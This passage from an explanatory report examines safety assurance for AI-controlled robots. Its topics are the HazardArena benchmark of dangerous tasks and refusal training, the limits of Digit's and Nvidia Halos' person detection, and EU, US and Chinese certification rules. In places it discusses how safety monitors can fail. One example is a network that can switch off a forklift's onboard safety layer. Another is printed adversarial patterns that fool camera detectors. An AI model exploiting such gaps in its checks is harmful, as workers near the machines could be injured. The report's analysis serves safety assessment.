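If those probabilities average 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. Other measures track how abruptly the model's commands change from one moment to the next, rather than its probabilities, because a model that switches back and forth between two plans tends to produce jerky movements.

Several of the measures correlated moderately to strongly with the experts' ratings, so they could help developers choose which runs to review. They are less suitable for triggering a safety stop, because the experts rated many of π0's runs as poor even though the model was generally confident. A stop triggered by low confidence would not activate if the model was confident while moving the robot towards someone's arm.

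### Recognising a dangerous task

Speed limits and obstacle detection can't prevent harm that comes from the task itself, such as handing a knife to a baby. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise such tasks. It uses pairs of scenes that need almost the same movements, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stove in the dangerous one.

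The pairs help to distinguish caution from lack of skill. A robot that does the safe task but not the dangerous one may have recognised the danger, while one that fails at both is probably just incapable. The researchers also recorded whether the robot came close to causing the harm, so that a robot that dropped the power bank just above the stove didn't count as safe.

Four models trained only on safe tasks were tested in simulation on ten pairs of tasks, each with one safe and one dangerous task. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and came close to causing harm in 61% of the dangerous ones.

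Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with π0 on a real robot arm, using a soft mannequin for the baby and harmless substitutes for other hazards. In a second version, they added demonstrations in which the robot begins a dangerous task and then backs away. They ran each dangerous task 100 times with each version.

| Type of task | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Safe, with refusal training | Dangerous, with refusal training |
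|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into a slot or socket | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away rubbish or valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Refusal training worked very well on these tasks, with almost no loss of usefulness. But two dangerous outcomes in 500 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. The refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scene as the tests, so the result is little evidence about dangers that nobody thought to include. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked and sounded alike, such as the tasks with the baby.

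The team also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could halt the robot. It caught an average of 77% of the dangerous tasks across seven types of hazard. It caught all of those involving electricity, fire or privacy, but none that would destroy someone's property, and it wrongly halted a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. The judge is useful as an extra layer of protection, but it couldn't be the safety function.

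### Digit at work

Digit is among the few humanoid robots that do paid work in warehouses and factories. Agility told Bloomberg in September 2026 that Digits were working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours in total. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Digits lift plastic boxes from mobile robots onto conveyors.

Agility Robotics says every Digit robot it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because the robot's movements and risk of falling make it unsafe to approach. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company describes these barriers as about waist high.

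Digit has also passed an on-site inspection by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that such inspections cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and interaction with people, and that each applies only to the site inspected. It also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which is an overstatement. The inspection is good evidence about that installation, but it doesn't show that Digit can work safely next to people without a barrier.

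Agility wants to remove the barriers with its next model, Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026. The company says the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described Digit 5 as under development.

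In the McKinsey interview, Agility says that a robot coming down an aisle must first recognise that it is facing a person and "not a stone pillar". Agility says it has solved this hard problem, but its published descriptions don't include how often the detector misses someone or how long detection takes. Both figures are needed to calculate a safe distance.

The 65,000 hours can't fill this gap. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the 3/T rule would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, and PL d requires 46 times as much evidence. More importantly, earlier models worked those hours behind barriers, so the hours provide almost no evidence about whether Digit 5 will detect a person in its path.

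Agility rightly wants developers to measure how often safety-related AI fails, identify the causes, and keep checking performance after robots go into service. If the company published those measurements for Digit 5, its claims would be much easier to assess.

### Nvidia's Halos

Digit 5 will run its person detection on a computer from Nvidia's Halos safety system. Nvidia says this computer has a separate safety processor, with its own power supply and clock, that is suitable for functions up to SIL 3. The isolation protects simple safety logic from faults elsewhere in the computer, but it doesn't reduce the number of people that a network fails to detect.

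Nvidia also offers a Halos design that uses cameras mounted around a building. The design's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own safety sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. The Halos software tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the software detects nobody in the loading area, a simple program on the safety processor switches off the forklift's onboard safety system. If a worker enters the area, the program switches it back on.

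A monitor checks the camera feeds for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as those taken after a light has failed. When it finds a problem, the program restores the forklift's onboard safety functions until conditions recover. This fallback is sensible because it returns the forklift to its slower but better understood behaviour.

But the network has a more dangerous role in this design than in a Simplex system, where a conventional safety layer can always override it. Here the network's output can switch that layer off. If the network misses a worker in an image that looks ordinary, the monitor has nothing unusual to flag, and the forklift keeps moving without the sensors that might have stopped it.

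If someone walks into the loading area once an hour while the forklift's onboard protection is off, the cameras and software can miss at most one entry in a million to stay within PL d. Nvidia says that the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this example, but Nvidia gives no miss rate. The design still trades safety against productivity, because the forklift works faster only while its onboard protection is off, although Nvidia says the two are "no longer in tension".

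## Rules and standards for certifying robots near people

To sell the warehouse robot in Europe, a company assesses it against the law, signs a declaration that the robot complies and attaches the CE mark. The company doesn't need a licence from a government agency, but for certain products an outside testing organisation has to take part in the assessment. Whether the robot is one of these products depends on how it detects people.

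From 20 January 2027, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most powered equipment with moving parts, except products with their own rules, such as cars and aircraft.

### Who checks the robot

The company starts with a risk assessment. The robot must then meet every relevant "essential health and safety requirement" in the Regulation. These requirements are short and general. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Following them is voluntary, but a product that complies with them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

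By default, the company does the assessment itself. For some products on a separate list, it needs a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work.

| How the robot detects people | Who assesses the detection |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner from a supplier | The supplier, if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it follows them fully; otherwise a notified body |
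| Camera and a network that keeps learning, from a supplier | A notified body; the robot doesn't need a second outside check just because it contains the component |
| Camera and a network that keeps learning, built into the robot by its maker | A notified body, for that system only |
| Camera and a frozen network, built into the robot by its maker | Disputed: a notified body or the robot's maker |

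When a company must use a notified body, it can choose one of three procedures. The notified body can examine the design, after which the company ensures that every robot matches it. Alternatively, the notified body can approve the company's whole quality system or check each robot individually.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it's unclear whether this requirement covers the warehouse robot, whose network stops learning before it leaves the factory.

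On the narrow reading, a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving. The recitals of the EU law, the introductory notes that explain its aims, exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network does neither once it is in service. The word "self-evolving" would also add nothing to "machine learning" if it covered every trained network. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties.

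The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the rule broadly, arguing that it also covers networks that developers have frozen, because a network evolves during training and the results appear in operation. The recitals give this reading some support. They justify outside assessment by characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network depends on its data and is just as hard to interpret as one that is still learning. The excluded software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is a poor description of a network trained on examples. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

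The narrow reading fits the wording better than the broad one but fits the purpose less well. It also leads to a strange result. If a supplier sells a camera detector with a frozen network, the detector is on the special list under either reading, because it detects people. Without a harmonised standard that covers its AI, a notified body would probably have to assess it. But if the robot's maker builds the same detector into its own robot, the maker can do the assessment alone.

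The dispute also affects accident investigations. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. On the narrow reading, a robot with a frozen network doesn't have to record this data.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November, including one on cybersecurity. In October, the drafters still hadn't agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. With about six weeks left, the robot's maker has no official answer on whether the network is covered. The cautious choice is to assume it is and hire a notified body.

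### How the AI Act now applies

Until July 2026, an AI component with a safety function in a machine was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus on AI then amended both laws, and only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

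Manufacturers had lobbied for the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that avoiding a double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that the amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the trade unions' objection that the change leaves AI safeguards for machinery unsettled until 2028. But machinery would probably have had to wait as long without the amendment, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. The unions' stronger complaint is that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over. The law requires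 only that the level of protection be "consistent" with the AI Act.

The dispute about frozen networks could also affect how the AI Act applies to them. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product has to undergo outside assessment. If a frozen network doesn't need that assessment, the Act may not apply its requirements for high-risk systems to it either.

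### Requirements without agreed methods

The table shows how the two laws deal with the main weaknesses of neural networks, and what a company still can't look up anywhere.

| Weakness | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | AI Act requirement to be carried over by August 2028 | No agreed method for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results may not hold in use | Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Appropriate accuracy and sufficiently representative data | Showing that a network misses people rarely enough |
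| Nobody can read the design | Self-evolving systems must record data about safety decisions | Users must be able to interpret the output | Showing that a network has no hidden fault |
| People can manipulate the input | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | Measures against adversarial examples and tampered training data | Choosing which attacks to test, and how strong they should be |

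Taken literally, the Machinery Regulation's rule about errors is very hard to meet with a neural network, which is expected to make some errors. But if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation only requires the company to design the machine to come as close to it as possible.

That clause does little to help the warehouse robot's maker. A laser scanner can already stop a slow robot in wide aisles, so a company that replaced the scanner with a network could hardly argue that nothing better exists. The clause is more relevant to a robot that must distinguish a hand from the object it is holding, which no conventional safety sensor can do. Even then, there is no agreed way to measure "as close as possible".

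EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed in August that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Regulation. Companies can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but those are also late, which is partly why lawmakers postponed the Act's requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the new ones are available, and to consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

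That advice matters for printed patterns, because researchers have published so many attacks of this kind that a company would struggle to call them unforeseeable. The Regulation separately requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against corruption, and a standard on this was due in October 2026. But a pattern on a jacket corrupts neither, since the camera records it accurately and the software runs as designed.

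Software updates are another weak point. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine has to assess it again, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that require new protective measures. A planned update with a retrained network therefore isn't a substantial modification, even though retraining can make the network worse at detecting people in dim aisles. The company is supposed to consider planned updates in its original risk assessment, before it knows how the new network will behave. The robot must also keep a log of its safety software versions for five years, so an investigator could at least find out which network was running.

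### Standards for wheels and legs

For a wheeled robot that only carries goods, the closest standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. It requires PL d for detecting people, the level the warehouse robot needs.

If the company adds an arm to lift boxes, ISO 10218 applies too. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the industrial robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and workpieces. The new edition includes the force limits and separation-distance rules that were previously in a separate specification. It requires safety functions to reach set performance levels, generally under ISO 13849-1. The software section of ISO 13849-1 doesn't specifically address AI, so the company can find out how reliable its detector must be, but not how to prove that a neural network is that reliable.

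Existing standards don't automatically satisfy the new Regulation either. In April 2026, the European Commission said reviewers had nearly finished comparing about 670 machinery standards with the Regulation, and that it would add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements such as those on AI.

At the same meeting, France pointed out that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, allows alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while the Regulation appears to require guards. This conflict could affect any robot without a fence. Those present agreed that the draft needed improvement, but did not agree on whether guards should be the only acceptable solution.

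If the company gives the robot legs, the same law applies, but its rules on stopping are harder to follow. After a normal stop, the machine has to cut the energy supply to its motors, which would make a standing robot fall. The Regulation also allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A legged robot could use this, but balancing would then become part of the safety function, as it does for Digit.

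The standards for such robots aren't ready. None of the five relevant ISO texts covered in a Robot Magazine guide had been published as of September, according to a summary in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively, including two-legged ones | In preparation, with no publication date |
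| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | In final approval |

The older 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is available, but it covers only personal care robots, such as those that carry people or help them move. Which standard applies depends on the robot's job, not its appearance. The same humanoid could come under an industrial standard on a production line and a service standard in a hotel, so a buyer has to define the job before choosing a robot.

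ISO 25785-1 will fill an important gap by setting requirements for balance and falls. But complying with it will give a presumption of conformity in Europe only if it becomes a harmonised standard, and a standard on balance doesn't show how to assure a network that detects people.

### Grading AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, comes closest to general advice on using AI in safety functions, and IBF Solutions describes it as a first basis for doing so. It grades each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in the system.

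| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions | The network decides whether to stop for a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is getting dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) the ability to make decisions about the safety function | A tool writes the stop function's code (B1) or suggests extra tests (B2) |
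| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans routes, which changes how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept separate so that it can't affect it | A network counts stock |

A technology's class depends on whether it can meet existing safety standards. Class I technology can meet them. A small learned decision tree might be in this class if engineers can read all of it. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the necessary properties. For class III, no such methods are known.

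The usage levels show how much the robot's architecture matters. If a conventional scanner decides when to stop, the same camera network drops from A1 to C. Nvidia's forklift design would presumably be at A1, since its network can cause the onboard safety sensors to be switched off.

The classes are harder to apply, because two assessors could agree on all the evidence and still choose different classes. Engineers can test a person detector on varied data and manipulated inputs, and monitor it, which suggests class II. But if class II requires methods that demonstrate fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, most detectors are still in class III.

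ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it. A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. Agility Robotics, which is helping to write it, wants it to cover measuring and monitoring AI failures. Until the specification is finished, robot makers have no counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800, which at least gives car makers a common structure for their safety arguments.

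### The American and Chinese routes

In the United States, no federal agency approves an industrial robot before sale. Employers must legally keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can penalise them if they don't. Manufacturers follow voluntary standards, and customers may ask a recognised laboratory to inspect an installation, as happened with Digit.

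This system lets a company put a new kind of robot to work before a standard for it exists, but the evidence then depends heavily on what customers, insurers and laboratories demand. American experts are drafting a technical report on robots that balance actively, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, alongside the ISO work. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding rules. Agility would benefit from that approach and is helping to write the standards.

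China is producing standards much faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the national market regulator has approved six, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The perception standard, at least, is recommended and not compulsory by itself. It covers what perception systems can do and how well, and should make products easier to compare. Its drafters included the robot makers Unitree and UBTECH.

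Judging by their subjects, none of the six is specifically about safety. A standard way to measure perception would still help a safety assessor, because two companies' detection rates are hard to compare if they come from different tests. But a score that ranks robots doesn't show whether the best one is safe enough.

The industry ministry's broader draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ones on safety governance, ethics and grading robots' capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In June, without waiting for these standards, the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

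### Should deployment wait?

The case for waiting is that a certificate means little without an agreed way to test what it certifies. A notified body can check the company's files, repeat some tests and reject poor work, but it is no better able than the company to show that a network will detect the next kneeling person. Workers may trust the certificate anyway and be hurt if it is wrong. Aviation authorities faced the same lack of methods and kept neural networks out of their two highest assurance levels.

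Ståhl and Romani illustrate the danger with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They want the Commission to act well before the 2028 deadline, though they don't call for a halt to deployment.

The case against waiting is partly economic. In PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machine builders' association argues that uncertainty over the AI Act is already delaying industrial AI that companies urgently need. Waiting could also leave workers less safe, because people walk in front of ordinary forklifts every day and even an imperfect braking system could prevent some collisions. Engineers also need data from real workplaces to develop good test methods.

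The forklift example supports both sides. If the AI only supplements the driver's attention, a missed detection does little harm, as with the power-line detector for helicopter crews. If the forklift has no driver and no other way to detect people, the same miss could be fatal. It therefore seems reasonable to hold back machines whose only protection is a network at level A1, and to allow those that keep a conventional safeguard.

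The second group could also supply the missing evidence. As in aviation's shadow operations, the warehouse robot's maker could keep the laser scanner in control of stopping the robot and record every person the scanner stopped for but the camera network missed. A site with 200 robots would collect the 3 million hours needed for PL d in three years, if the company didn't retrain the network during that time. Someone would still have to check which of the scanner's many stops were for people, and find another way to count the people whom both the scanner and the network missed.
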